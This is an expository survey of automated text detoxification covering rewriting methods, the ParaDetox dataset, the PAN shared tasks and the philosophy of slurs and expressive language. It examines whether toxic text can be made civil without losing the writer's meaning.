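# Meaning preservation and unintended erasure in automated text detoxification

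## What automated detoxification is and how rewriters work

Text detoxification is the automatic rewriting of rude, obscene or insulting text into civil text that should mean the same thing. In *ParaDetox*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) trained a model to do this. It rewrote the online complaint "economies of venezuela, iraq, etc still shit" as "economies of venezuela, iraq etc are still bad", which removes the swear word but keeps the writer's negative claim about the economies.

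Platforms usually delete abusive posts, which removes the content along with the abuse. In *Fighting Offensive Language on Social Media with Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, Melnyk, Nogueira dos Santos and Padhi (2018) proposed rewriting the posts instead. A reader could see a polite version of an offensive post rather than a gap, and a writer about to post something offensive could get a politer draft.

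Most researchers treat detoxification as a kind of text style transfer, which means changing a text's style, such as its formality or politeness, while keeping its content. Here, the style is toxicity. This approach works well for "still shit" but badly for an insult, where the rude part is the message. TextDetox, a research initiative led from the Technical University of Munich that has built much of the field's multilingual data, wants a rewriter's output to be non-toxic, keep the source's meaning and read fluently. It scores each of these three goals and ranks systems by the product, called the joint score (J). The second goal is called meaning preservation, or content preservation in many papers, and means keeping the source's non-toxic content.

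Broadly, a text is toxic if people would be likely to judge it rude, abusive or hateful. Researchers estimate that likelihood with a toxicity classifier, a model that has its own biases about dialect and identity words. Detoxification datasets mostly use a narrower definition. Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, cover only vulgar or profane language and leave out deep insults and hatred towards people or groups. Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Detoxifying Text with MARCO*, also address subtle bias. For example, they rewrite "You'll be fine! Just talk like a white person", which contains no obscenities, as "Just talk like a good person". Results for the two kinds of toxicity are hard to compare, because removing swearing often leaves a neutral message, while removing the bias from a remark may not.

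### Three practices with one name

Besides rewriting, researchers use "detoxification" to mean steering a language model to produce less toxic output, or filtering toxic documents out of a model's training data.

Steering has no source message to protect. Hallinan and colleagues note that a rewriter has to remove toxicity and keep the non-toxic meaning, whereas steered generation only has to produce a non-toxic continuation of a prompt. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) gives an example with the prompt "Get your head out of your... let's be polite here". The unmodified model, a small version of Qwen3, continued with "get your ass back to work" and more, which scored 0.989 for toxicity. The steered model wrote "shall we? – and look at the facts" and scored 0.001. This erased nobody's opinion, because no person had written the original continuation. Steering can reduce the variety of a model's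 output, however, so *UniDetox* (2025) compares steering methods on the diversity of the generated text as well as its toxicity.

Filtering removes whole documents, so a single slur can eliminate an entire page. The effect shows up only later, in the trained model's knowledge and writing.

Evidence about filtering, rewriting or steering does not automatically apply to the other two. Suppose a filter discards many documents by one group of speakers. A rewriter given the same documents might change one word in each or remove everything distinctive about them, and we cannot tell which from a study of the filter. We also cannot judge a steered model by a rewriter's high similarity to its source, because a steered model has no source. All three practices use toxicity classifiers, so a classifier's mistakes can affect all of them, but the same mistake can lead a filter to discard a document and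 a rewriter to make a needless edit.

Some papers mix these practices. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) rewrites toxic training text instead of discarding it. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) has a language model rewrite toxic generated text, then uses the rewrites as data for detoxifying a model. *CausalDetox* (2026) takes 11,915 sentences from ParaDetox, a dataset made for rewriting, and uses them as prompts for a model to continue. A score on ParaDetox can therefore measure steered generation rather than rewriting.

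### How a rewriter works

The oldest method deletes any word that appears on a list of bad words. It reduces the complaint about Venezuela and Iraq to "economies of venezuela, iraq, etc still", which loses the claim because the swear word was the predicate. Deletion works better where profanity only adds emphasis, as in "What the hell is this about?" It removes only listed words, so its coverage depends on the list. The lists that Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025) assembled for 15 languages in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* range from 133 entries for Hindi to 141,000 for Russian, partly because words take more forms in some languages than in others.

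Masking and filling replaces the toxic word instead of deleting it. Dale, Voronov and colleagues (2021), in *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models*, built a widely used version called CondBERT on top of BERT, a model that learns language by guessing hidden words from their context. CondBERT finds the words most associated with toxicity, hides them, collects BERT's suggestions for each gap and penalises the toxic ones. For the running example, it produced "economies of venezuela, iraq, etc still exist today". The sentence is civil and grammatical but loses the complaint, because CondBERT has to fill the gap and "exist today" fits the surrounding words about as well as "bad" does.

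Hallinan and colleagues' system, MaRCo, is a more elaborate version that needs no word list. It uses three copies of BART, a model that learns to repair damaged sentences. One copy (the expert) has had further training on a million non-toxic comments, another (the anti-expert) on 100,000 toxic ones, and the base copy has had neither. MaRCo hides each word of the input in turn and compares what the expert and the anti-expert predict for the gap. Where their predictions differ by more than a set threshold, the word stays masked. Then the system writes the sentence out again, drawing each next word from the distribution

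softmax(z + α₁z⁺ − α₂z⁻),

where z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the raw scores that the base model, the expert and the anti-expert give to each candidate word, α₁ and α₂ set the strength of the two influences, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The base model sees the original sentence and tends to copy it. The other two see only the masked version, and they pull hardest where they disagree. If the pull is too weak to overcome the copying, the original word comes back, which gives harmless words some protection against a mistaken mask.

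A rewriter can also paraphrase the whole sentence. ParaGeDi, the other system from Dale and colleagues, combines a general paraphrasing model with small language models of toxic and non-toxic style, which reweight the candidates for each next word. The output reads more naturally than a patched sentence, but any word can change. For the running example, ParaGeDi wrote "economies of venezuela, iraq, etc still intact", which is nearly the opposite of the original complaint.

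A classifier can also guide the rewriter, as in the 2018 system of Melnyk and colleagues. They had no pairs of offensive and polite sentences to learn from, so they trained a model to turn an offensive sentence into an inoffensive one and back again. The model was penalized when the classifier detected the wrong style and when converting the sentence back failed to recover the original. They then removed both the backward conversion and attention, the mechanism that lets the model refer to the source words as it writes. With only the classifier guiding the model, the share of outputs the classifier accepted on Twitter data rose from 99.63% to 100%, but content similarity fell from 0.947 to 0.876. Even the full system tended to replace swear words with "big", as in "what big century are you living in?"

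Training on examples avoids much of this. Given enough toxic sentences paired with neutral versions written by people, a model can learn to rewrite one as the other, much as a translation system learns from translated texts. BART trained on ParaDetox pairs produced the "are still bad" version, which keeps the negative judgement and supplies the missing verb. Logacheva and colleagues had researchers rate the outputs of several systems on 200 test sentences. The raters found the content preserved in 92.5% of cases for the trained BART, against 44.5% for deletion, 41.5% for ParaGeDi and 25% for CondBERT. The trained model had an advantage because its training and test sentences came from the same collection, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. Some later systems add reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own outputs using a reward for each. The reward in *Text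 Detoxification* (2025) is λ·NonToxic(o) + Sim(s, o), where s is the source, o is the output and λ sets how much non-toxicity counts against similarity. Such a reward accounts for meaning only as far as the similarity score can detect it.

Finally, one can ask a large language model to rewrite the text. Pesaranghader, Verma and Bharadwaj (2024), in *GPT-DETOX*, prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo either with an instruction alone or with a few worked examples, and their best setting with examples beat the earlier trained systems on ParaDetox. Prompts have since become more detailed. Dang and D'Elia (2025), in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, tell the model to find the toxic elements, work out what the sentence means, rewrite it in neutral words and check the result. For the running example, that would mean marking "shit", noting that the writer thinks the economies are still doing badly, and finding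 a civil way to say so. Deletion and word replacement don't include a step for stating the meaning. This step shifts the risk to interpretation, because a model that misunderstands the sentence will carry the mistake into its rewrite.

### How the ParaDetox pairs came about

A large share of trained rewriters learned from ParaDetox or from datasets modelled on it, so it matters how ParaDetox was made. Logacheva and colleagues took 7,000 toxic sentences each from Reddit, Twitter and the Jigsaw collections of labelled online comments. They used only sentences of 5 to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that a classifier rated toxic with confidence above 0.8. Workers on the crowdsourcing platform Toloka did three tasks. Some rewrote a sentence so that it no longer sounded offensive but kept its meaning, or answered that they couldn't. Others judged whether the original and the rewrite meant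 the same thing. A third group checked whether the rewrite still contained offence or swearing. Sentences with no acceptable rewrite stayed out of the dataset. The dataset contains 20,437 rewrites of 12,610 sentences and cost $811.55 to collect.

The workers made only 1.36 changes per sentence on average, though nobody told them to edit lightly, and the average length fell from 12.1 words to 10.4. The payment rules probably contributed. Workers earned two cents for a page of five sentences, and were paid for a rewrite only if it passed both the meaning check and the toxicity check. Cutting or replacing the offending word is the quickest way to pass both, while a bolder rewrite takes longer and gives the checkers more to object to. Deleting or replacing the most common swear words made up roughly a quarter of the edits to Reddit and Twitter sentences, but only about 3% of the edits to Jigsaw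 comments. The Jigsaw comments were also the hardest to rewrite, and only 3,054 of the 7,000 ended up with an accepted version.

Workers also made some small edits unrelated to toxicity. They corrected spelling and punctuation, replaced colloquial phrases with more standard ones, and replaced neutral words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms. A model trained on these pairs therefore learns from examples of standardising people's English as well as examples of removing abuse, and the data does not label which edits are which.

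Later collections used other methods. For the 2025 shared task, Dementieva and colleagues told annotators to rephrase wherever possible and to delete only as a last resort. *AraDetox* (El-Haj, 2026) abandoned minimal edits and used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to reformulate 10,500 Arabic posts in Modern Standard Arabic and three regional varieties, producing eight rewrites per post. Similarity scores stayed high even though the wording changed substantially. But the four varieties cannot all match the writer's own, so this design treats dialect as something a rewriter may choose.

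### From 2018 to the present

Work on detoxification as style transfer began in 2018 with Melnyk and colleagues, whose method could handle only offence that lay in particular words. Tran, Zhang and Soleymani (2020), in *Towards A Friendly Online Community*, replaced offensive words and then smoothed the sentence with a second model. CondBERT and ParaGeDi followed for English in 2021. That year, *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language* found the same trade-off in Russian, where word replacement left most of the sentence alone but read awkwardly, and free generation read naturally. ParaDetox made training on pairs the standard approach in 2022. The first shared task, a competition in which teams run their systems on common data, was also held that year and covered Russian. By 2024, researchers were also prompting language models to detoxify text, and competitions covered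 many languages at once.

Two of those competitions shaped most current work. Both ran at PAN, a long-standing series of shared tasks on text analysis. The 2024 edition covered nine languages, including English, Spanish, Hindi and Amharic, and the organisers limited it to explicit toxicity, meaning rude words alongside some neutral content. PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024* (2024) reports that, in human evaluation, rewrites by people averaged 0.85 and the best system averaged 0.77. Quality varied a lot by language, with one team scoring 0.84 on Chinese and 0.34 on Hindi.

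The 2025 edition added Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), with no training pairs for them. On the nine older languages, mT0, a multilingual model trained on detoxification pairs, averaged 0.675 on the automatic joint score, compared with 0.637 for GPT-4 with a plain prompt. On the six new ones, GPT-4 was slightly ahead, 0.579 to 0.572. Dementieva and colleagues conclude that a basic prompt is not enough. More elaborate prompting may be enough, since a team that trained nothing, but had DeepSeek write several versions and picked the best, scored 0.6850 on the older languages. The top score there was 0.6852, from Dang and D'Elia's system, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model trained on about 18,000 pairs. Dang and D'Elia also warn that detoxification "could silence the very people it aims to protect", a problem they set aside for the competition.

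*Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) does not list detoxification among its five tasks, but research continues elsewhere. *AMEND* (2026) has language models propose several complete rewrites and uses a separate critic to judge each quality, so that the judgment of politeness cannot influence the judgment of meaning. Older methods are still used in specialised settings. *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue* (2026) uses masked-word suggestions to generate milder versions of offensive comments in software communities, then removes those that are ungrammatical or have lost the context.

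Much recent work focuses on languages with little data. One approach is to translate the text into English, detoxify it there and translate it back, but on the six languages added in 2025 this averaged 0.342, well below the 0.482 for returning the toxic text unchanged. In *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages*, Alimova, Monogov and colleagues (2026) translated training pairs instead of inputs. They translated Russian pairs into Tatar, kept 38,380 that passed a similarity check, and trained a model on them. The system generates 180 candidates for each sentence and keeps the one with the best combination of neutrality and similarity. On the 2025 Tatar test it scored 0.695, compared with 0.636 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.562 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.825 for human rewrites. Some of its lead over the other models may come from the selection step, since the final grading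 used the same similarity model as that step and a closely related toxicity classifier.

When even less data is available, researchers return to word lists. Agbeyangi (2026), in *Text Detoxification in isiXhosa and Yorùbá*, had 178 sentence pairs for each language. His system flags toxic sentences with a simple statistical classifier, then looks up a ready-made rewrite or, if there is none, replaces listed words. He reports that it preserved every non-toxic sentence. The design largely ensures this, because the system leaves a sentence unchanged unless the classifier flags it. But the classifier's accuracy on isiXhosa was between 61% and 72%, and a civil sentence flagged by mistake can still lose any word on the list.

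## What a toxic sentence means besides its toxicity

Detoxification can keep one part of a sentence's meaning and lose another, so it helps to separate four layers: the claim about the world, the writer's stance and purpose, the feeling the wording expresses, and what others can infer about the writer from it.

### The four layers

The claim is what must be the case for the sentence to be true. "Economies of venezuela, iraq, etc still shit" is true only if those economies are doing badly and were doing badly before. The claim is usually what a reader could deny by answering "that's false". Sometimes the swear word expresses the claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* gives an example in which one speaker says that Tom fucked Jerry for the first time last week, and another replies that it was the second time. They disagree about a fact, which is lost if a rewriter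 deletes the verb. "Moron" seems to contain a claim too, since it ascribes low intelligence to someone as well as insulting them.

Stance is a writer's position on or attitude towards a subject, such as support, opposition or anger. A speech act is what a writer does by writing something, such as complaining, threatening, joking or showing solidarity. Two sentences can make much the same claim but differ in stance and speech act. "The economies of Venezuela and Iraq continue to face difficulties" is roughly as true as the original, but it reads as neutral financial reporting rather than a complaint.

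Expressive force is the feeling a writer shows through the wording instead of describing it. The linguist Christopher Potts, who built a formal theory of it, argues in *The expressive dimension* that words like "damn" and "bastard" act on a conversation as soon as someone utters them. He models this by giving each context an emotional setting, which every such word changes. In his theory, descriptive meaning never depends on expressive meaning, so "the damn dog ate the cake" is true in the same circumstances as "the dog ate the cake".

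The attitude an expressive word conveys is also unaffected by the grammar around it. Sauerland (2007), in *Beyond Unpluggability*, uses the phrase "that damn bastard John", which conveys the speaker's low opinion of John however deeply it is embedded in a sentence. In "If that damn bastard John comes, I'll leave", John's arrival is hypothetical, but the speaker's dislike of him is not. Expressive words are hard to paraphrase as well. Potts, quoted in Mildenberger's *Expressives, Majoratives, and Ineffability*, says speakers are "never fully satisfied" with a purely descriptive version. If that is right, replacing an expressive word with a description always loses some of its meaning.

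Social meaning is what others can infer about people from their wording, such as where they come from, what circles they move in, and what kind of person they are presenting themselves as. Eckert (2019) points out in *The limits of meaning* that a New Jersey accent shows where a speaker is from without the speaker mentioning it. Listeners interpret such cues in light of what else they believe about the speaker. In an experiment by Kathryn Campbell-Kibler that Eckert describes, listeners who took a speaker for an educated northerner heard "-ing" as unremarkable and "-in'" as condescending. Listeners who took a speaker for a southerner heard "-ing" as trying too hard.

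The layers overlap. Eckert argues that semantic, pragmatic and social meaning differ less in what they are than in how people express them, along a continuum from stating something to showing it. A swear word shows the writer's feeling, and readers may also infer something about the writer's manners from it. Separating the layers is still useful because a rewrite can change one without changing the others. BART's "are still bad" version, for example, keeps the claim and the complaint but loses most of the exasperation.

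### Where a slur's contempt belongs

It is harder to say what slurs mean besides their toxicity. *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs* (Stojnić and Lepore, 2025) describes them as denigrating people purely for belonging to a group, and the obvious way to detoxify one is to substitute the group's ordinary name. *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the data used to train its rewriters. The toxic version is a German remark that there isn't a single black person in sight, worded with a slur, and the neutral version replaces the slur with the ordinary German word. Whether the two versions mean the same thing depends on whether the contempt is part of the slur's meaning.

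The philosopher Christopher Hom treats a slur's derogatory content as part of what the sentence claims. Camp (2014), in *The Semantics of Slurs*, quotes his definition of a slur for Chinese people, which is roughly someone who ought to face higher college admission standards, exclusion from management and so on, because of a list of stereotyped traits, all because of being Chinese. Nobody ought to face that, so on Hom's view the slur describes no one, and any sentence that calls a person by it is false. Replacing the slur with "Chinese" can then change the sentence's meaning enough to make a false sentence true.

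Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore instead excluded contempt from a slur's meaning. On their account, as Camp reports it, a slur conveys only group membership, as the neutral name does, and it offends people because its use is prohibited. A rewriter that replaces the slur with the neutral name would then lose no content.

Camp holds that a speaker who uses a slur performs two speech acts. The first is an ordinary statement, question or order about members of the group. The second endorses a perspective, a way of thinking about the group that treats its members as sharing an essence and keeps them at a distance. Replacing the slur with the group's neutral name keeps the first act but drops the endorsement. Camp (2013) observes in an earlier paper, *Slurring Perspectives*, that this perspective is hard to dislodge even though it is what an unbigoted listener most wants to resist.

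Camp supports the two-part account with two cases. In one, a racist offers to bet that a company will hire a black person and a lesbian before it considers a white man, and uses slurs for both. A decent person should refuse, but if someone accepts, the payoff fairly clearly depends only on whom the company hires. In the other, a bigot uses a slur to say how many Jews are inside a burning building. Listeners can and should take the number from the remark. If the slurs described no one, as Hom thinks, it is hard to see how anyone could settle the bet or how the remark could help a rescuer.

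The prohibition account has trouble explaining how meaning changes when a neutral name replaces a slur. Camp adapts an example from Hom, "Institutions that treat Chinese people as [slur] are racist". With the neutral name, the sentence condemns institutions for treating Chinese people as Chinese, and "I am Jewish, not a [slur]" becomes a contradiction. Camp adds that some bigots use slurs as their normal words for a group, apparently without feeling that they are breaking a taboo, and that ordinary swearing doesn't make listeners feel implicated the way a slur does.

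Still, a prohibition would explain why slurs offend in so many settings, including denials and questions. Beaver and Stanley call slurs hyper-projective because they can offend even inside quotation marks. Lepore has since given up the prohibition account, but he still doesn't accept that slurs have contemptuous content. He and Una Stojnić argue that no existing theory explains the whole pattern of offence. Jeshion (2025) notes in *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity* that this pattern includes the offence slurs cause when someone merely mentions them. Stojnić and Lepore's alternative centres on articulations, roughly the spoken or written forms of the word. Antony (2025) shares their doubts about content but replies that an articulation offends because people recognise it as a particular word.

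All this assumes that a slur has a neutral counterpart. Foster (2024), in *Busting the Ghost of Neutral Counterparts*, argues that people typically take a slur and its supposed counterpart to refer to groups that only partly overlap, because the stereotypes attached to the two words also only partly overlap. Replacing the slur could then change who the sentence is about.

For judging rewrites, Camp's account fits the cases best because it explains both why the bet can pay out and why the substitution sometimes produces nonsense. On that account, the German rewrite keeps what the writer said about who was in sight and removes the writer's endorsement of a racist outlook. Many people would want that, but it still changes what the writer communicated.

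### Five hard cases

**Friendly profanity.** El Attar and colleagues classify "I f*cking love this movie!!" as toxic because it is profane, though it has no hateful or offensive intent. The sentence claims that the writer loves the movie, its stance is enthusiastic, and its speech act is praise. The swear word adds intensity and a casual tone. *The Ineffable Case of Expressives* (2022) notes that such words can convey positive or negative feelings depending on context, and here the feeling is positive. "I love this movie!!" keeps the claim and the praise but is flatter. "I absolutely love this movie!!" recovers some of the force. Both versions remove only the profanity, since the original wasn't hostile.

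A toxic sentence can also report mistreatment, as in this invented post: "My landlord is a lying bastard, he kept my whole fucking deposit." The post accuses the landlord of keeping the money and of lying. "My landlord kept my deposit" drops the second accusation, which a rewriter can easily mistake for part of the insult because "lying" sits next to "bastard". "The deposit was not returned" also drops the landlord. Eckert cites research by Susan Ehrlich showing that defendants in sexual assault hearings commonly choose passives that leave out who did something. A good rewrite would be "My landlord lied to me and kept my whole deposit", which keeps both accusations and still works as a warning to other tenants. It loses the anger, however. Eckert observes that saying you are angry is less convincing than shouting "damn!", so adding "I'm angry" would restore only part of it.

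A slur is reclaimed when members of the group it names use it in a friendly, neutral or proud sense. "Queer" began as a slur, and many people now use it as an ordinary name for themselves. In the invented message "Out with my queers tonight, love you all", the writer says they are out with friends, expresses affection, and uses "queers" to present themselves as one of the group. Rewriting it as "Out with my friends tonight, love you all" keeps the claim and some of the warmth but loses the shared identity.

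Reclaimed slurs are hard for every theory of slurs to explain. If contempt is part of a slur's content, reclaiming the word must change that content or create a second meaning. If a prohibition causes the offence, members of the group must be exempt from it. On Camp's account, the friendly use would have to come without the derogatory perspective. But as Antony points out, reclaimed slurs still give offence when people use them as slurs. The same words can therefore be affectionate from one writer and abusive from another, and a rewriter given a single sentence usually has no information about who wrote it. Toxicity classifiers have the same problem and often flag the friendly use.

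A toxic sentence may quote abuse in order to report it. In "A man on the bus called me a [slur] and nobody said anything", the slur is part of the claim, because which word the man used is a fact about what happened. Replacing it with the neutral name gives "A man on the bus called me Chinese and nobody said anything", which no longer describes abuse. Deleting it leaves "A man on the bus called me", which seems to describe a phone call. "A man on the bus called me a racist slur" keeps the accusation but loses the exact word, which may be reasonable because slurs can hurt readers even in quotation. But it would be unreasonable to treat the writer as the abuser. Camp notes that listeners can attribute the contempt in a report to the person being reported, as when someone says their father screamed that he would never let them marry "that kraut Webster".

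Detoxification can remove meaning from a dialect sentence that contains no insult, without making it more civil. "I got me a beer" is ordinary grammar in the American South, and Eckert describes the extra "me" as a way to mark that an action benefits the person doing it. "I got a beer" therefore loses a small piece of meaning as well as the regional form. People don't judge anyone for using the form where it is local, but outsiders may. In another of Campbell-Kibler's experiments, students in California and North Carolina who thought a speaker was southern also judged the speaker to be rural and uneducated. Speakers also use such forms on purpose, and Eckert (2012) argues that linguistic variation helps create social meaning and doesn't just reflect it. Standardising the sentence therefore takes away a choice about self-presentation, even if it arguably protects the writer from prejudice.

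### The argument that detoxification preserves meaning

Most work on rewriting relies on an argument that researchers seldom spell out:

1. A text's toxicity lies in its wording.
2. Wording can change while content stays the same.
3. A rewrite preserves meaning as long as the content survives.

So a rewriter can remove the toxicity and preserve the meaning.

#### Does toxicity lie in the wording?

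If only profanity counts as toxic, as in most detoxification datasets, then a sentence's toxicity is separate from its meaning by definition. In an example from El Attar and colleagues, "I don't give a sh*t about your opinion!" stops being toxic once it reads "I don't care about your opinion!" This definition is clear and easy to apply, and it suits a site that just doesn't want swearing. But it has little to do with harm. It covers harmless swearing, such as the movie fan's, and misses every insult in clean language. The rewritten sentence about the opinion is also as dismissive as the original. *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2024) instead defines detoxification as removing "offensive or harmful meaning", which makes toxicity part of the meaning.

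Contempt can also remain after a slur is replaced. In one of Camp's examples, a speaker advises someone to get two Hispanic people, whom the speaker names with a slur, to clean up the yard. Camp explains that the speaker takes the outlook behind the slur to show that Hispanic people are suitable for the job. With a neutral word in place of the slur, the advice still rests on that assumption. Even the word "the", which is unlikely to be on a list of toxic words, can create distance. Eckert cites work by Eric Acton, who found that phrases like "the gays" tend to present a group as a monolith separate from the speaker, and that members of Congress use "the" more often for the other party than for their own. If the insult is the entire message, the text is non-detoxifiable, because any civil version would say something else.

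#### Can wording change while content stays the same?

There is good reason to think that a sentence's claims can be kept when its toxic wording is removed. McCready (2014), in *Expressives and Expressivity*, argues that truth-conditional content, the part of meaning that makes a sentence true or false, is always translatable. McCready is writing about translation, but if a claim can be expressed in another language, it can probably be reworded in the same one. In Camp's burning building example, a listener can pass on the number of people inside without repeating the slur. The ParaDetox workers also found acceptable rewrites for thousands of sentences.

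The case is weaker for expressive force, if Potts is right that descriptions never fully capture it. A rewriter can partly avoid this problem by using a milder expressive word or an exclamation mark instead of a description. That helps the movie fan more than the tenant, whose anger is harder to express in polite words.

Neural rewriters don't separate wording from content cleanly either. Bhan and colleagues treat detoxification as a search for the smallest edit that changes a classifier's verdict:

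x_cf = argmin_z c(x, z), subject to f(z) ≠ f(x).

Here x is the original text, z is a candidate rewrite, f is the toxicity classifier and c is the cost of the edit, such as how far the new text is from the old one. The system finds the words that most affect the classifier's output and replaces them until the classification changes. In the worked example, it replaced a swear word with "hell" and "you" with "they". The classifier rated the new sentence less toxic, but the sentence was now about different people. Bhan and colleagues add a step that repeats the search, guided by which replacements mattered most, and their method preserved non-toxic meaning better than earlier rewriters did. Still, as the example shows, a classifier learns whatever distinguishes toxic from non-toxic text, which can include whom a sentence addresses.

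A stronger model doesn't always avoid the trade-off between preserving meaning and removing toxicity. El Attar and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite texts in 15 languages, first with only an instruction to detoxify and then with a list of the toxic words in each text. With the list, average similarity to the source rose from 0.74 to 0.85, but the non-toxicity score fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Both scores rose with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. The prompt with the list also included an instruction to keep the meaning and style similar to the original, which may be why GPT-4.1-mini left more toxicity in place.

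Human ratings suggest that the difficulty depends on which "style" is being changed. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) compared human ratings of style change and content preservation in five existing datasets. For formality, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.387. For sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative, the correlation was −0.342, so rewrites that changed the sentiment more tended to keep less content. For making arguments more appropriate, probably the closest of these tasks to detoxification, it was only 0.103. Pauli and colleagues suggest that good rewrites tend to be good in every respect, which raises the correlation, but that large style changes can damage content, which lowers it. The negative correlation for sentiment fits the four layers, because the style being changed is the writer's stance.

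These findings all concern outputs. A model might represent style and content separately internally and still mix them when it writes, but that internal separation would not help the person whose sentence it changed.

#### Is it enough for the content to survive?

Detoxification has to give up some of a sentence's meaning, because a rewriter that preserved all of its expressive force could never tone it down. Many readers would happily lose a stranger's rage if they could still learn what the stranger thinks, and a writer who asks for a politer draft has already agreed to lose some force.

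It is hard to decide what counts as content. Pauli and colleagues ask whether a rewrite keeps the content that isn't part of the requested change in style. This standard is sensible, but it is circular unless someone specifies beforehand what is part of the change. Their own test set shows how easily the line between style and content can shift. To make a headline about the Chinese president having lunch with the Brazilian president more positive, they wrote a version in which the two "strengthen important ties over lunch". They designed this version to preserve the content, but the ties were not in the original headline.

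The argument also tends to use "content" in two senses. In the narrow sense, content is the claim, which a rewriter can usually keep while changing the wording, but a rewrite that keeps only the claim can make a complaint read like a news item. The broad sense covers everything the writer communicated. Keeping all of that would preserve the meaning, but no rewriter can do it while changing the wording. A workable standard would keep more than the claim and less than everything, depending on the text. The tenant's post can lose its swearing as long as the rewrite keeps both accusations and the mention of the landlord. The word a rewriter would remove from the message to friends can't be dropped in the same way, because it expresses their shared identity.

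## Toxic messages that cannot be rewritten without changing what they say

A text is non-detoxifiable if no civil version of it means the same thing. Logacheva and colleagues found such texts while collecting ParaDetox and give two examples: "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?" and "I've finally understood that wiki is nothing but a bunch of American racists." Neither contains a swear word to delete. The purpose of the question is to call someone stupid, so removing the insult would change its meaning. The second example accuses a group of people of racism, which will probably offend them however politely the writer words it.

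Other texts are hard to rewrite but do have a civil version, which a system or a hurried worker fails to find. Most of the systems that Logacheva and colleagues compared failed on "Your types of examples are idiotic". Deletion left "your types of examples are", and CondBERT replaced the insult with the compliment "very interesting". BART trained on ParaDetox pairs wrote "Your types of examples are not good", which is milder but keeps the criticism. Because a single acceptable rewrite shows that a text is detoxifiable, no number of failed attempts can prove that it isn't.

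Whether a toxic message can be rewritten depends on how much of its meaning has to survive. El-Haj rewrites an Arabic insult, "No, you are the dog, you pig", as "No, rather, you are the one behaving in an unacceptable manner", and counts this as preserving the criticism. The rewrite keeps the retort, which turns an accusation back on the person who made it. But the original didn't mention behaviour, so on a stricter view the insult was non-detoxifiable and the rewrite adds a complaint the writer never made.

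Whether a text can be detoxified also depends on how toxicity is defined. If only profanity counts, nearly every text can be, and the sentence about American racists isn't toxic. But many insults have no civil equivalent if the definition includes demeaning people.

### How leaving these texts out affects success rates

ParaDetox workers could answer "I can't rewrite the text" and give one of three reasons: the text was meaningless, it wasn't offensive, or removing the offence would change the meaning. They earned money for this answer only if at least one other worker agreed. Only the last reason makes a text non-detoxifiable, and workers gave it for sentences such as "obviously feminists cant be good mothers or wives". They considered other sentences inoffensive, including a complaint about racism that a classifier had confidently rated toxic. It asked how non-white students could possibly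 learn amid "white supremacy".

Logacheva and colleagues left the refused sentences out of the dataset and checked the test set by hand for any that remained. Excluding them makes sense for training, since a model shouldn't learn from bad rewrites, but it also means that reported success rates cover only texts that somebody had already managed to rewrite. Of the 21,000 sentences sent to workers, only 60% ended up with an accepted rewrite.

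Researchers rated 76% of the trained BART's outputs as non-toxic, faithful and fluent. The success rate on ordinary toxic posts is probably well below that, because the test left out sentences that had no accepted rewrite. Counting all of those sentences as failures would lower the figure to about 46%. That estimate is too pessimistic, because some of them were harmless or gibberish, and others may have had a good rewrite that no worker found.

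Later collections also select their inputs. *MultiParaDetox* (2024), which extends the method to new languages, lets annotators skip texts they can't rewrite and excludes any sentence in which at least half the words are toxic. The 2024 collection by Dementieva and colleagues, which leaves out deep insults by definition, has 1,103 rewrites from 3,521 toxic German sentences and 1,000 from 1,380 Chinese ones. Those shares don't reliably show how much German or Chinese abuse can be detoxified, because the round total for Chinese suggests that annotators stopped at a target.

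The ParaDetox project page, *Text Detoxification with Parallel Data*, releases the refused sentences and suggests using them to train a classifier that predicts whether a sentence can be detoxified.

### Rewriting anyway and warning the user

A system in everyday use has no control over its inputs, so it needs a way to handle texts that have no faithful civil version. Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, present DetoxLLM, which rewrites such texts anyway. It first explains why the input is toxic and writes a non-toxic version. A separate model, the paraphrase detector, then compares the two versions, and the system warns the user if their meanings seem to differ.

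ChatGPT generated most of the training data. It wrote civil versions of toxic posts and toxic versions of civil ones, then labelled whether each pair had the same meaning, using five pairs that the researchers had labelled by hand as examples. Khondaker and colleagues kept the pairs whose meaning had changed, so the rewriter could learn to produce civil text for any input. The detector, a BERT model trained on ChatGPT's labels, could learn to flag the cases where the rewrite changed the message.

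They tested the detector on pairs of toxic sentences and their rewrites. For pairs that keep the meaning, they used human rewrites from ParaDetox. For pairs that change it, they took sentences that ParaDetox workers had been unable to rewrite, ran them through their own rewriter, and assumed that every result had a different meaning. The detector classified 82.7% of the pairs correctly. The best off-the-shelf detector, a BERT model trained on general paraphrases, scored 79.3%. Another off-the-shelf model scored 50%, apparently because it labeled every pair a paraphrase. If so, about half the pairs were labeled as keeping the meaning, and random guessing would also score about 50%.

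The lead over the off-the-shelf detector is small, and the test may be easier than it looks. The pairs that keep the meaning are light human edits, while the others are machine rewrites by DetoxLLM, which edits heavily even when it doesn't need to. On ParaDetox's test sentences, DetoxLLM's outputs averaged 59 out of 100 for similarity to the source, compared with 86 for the ParaDetox model's. A detector could therefore do well by detecting heavy editing, without assessing meaning.

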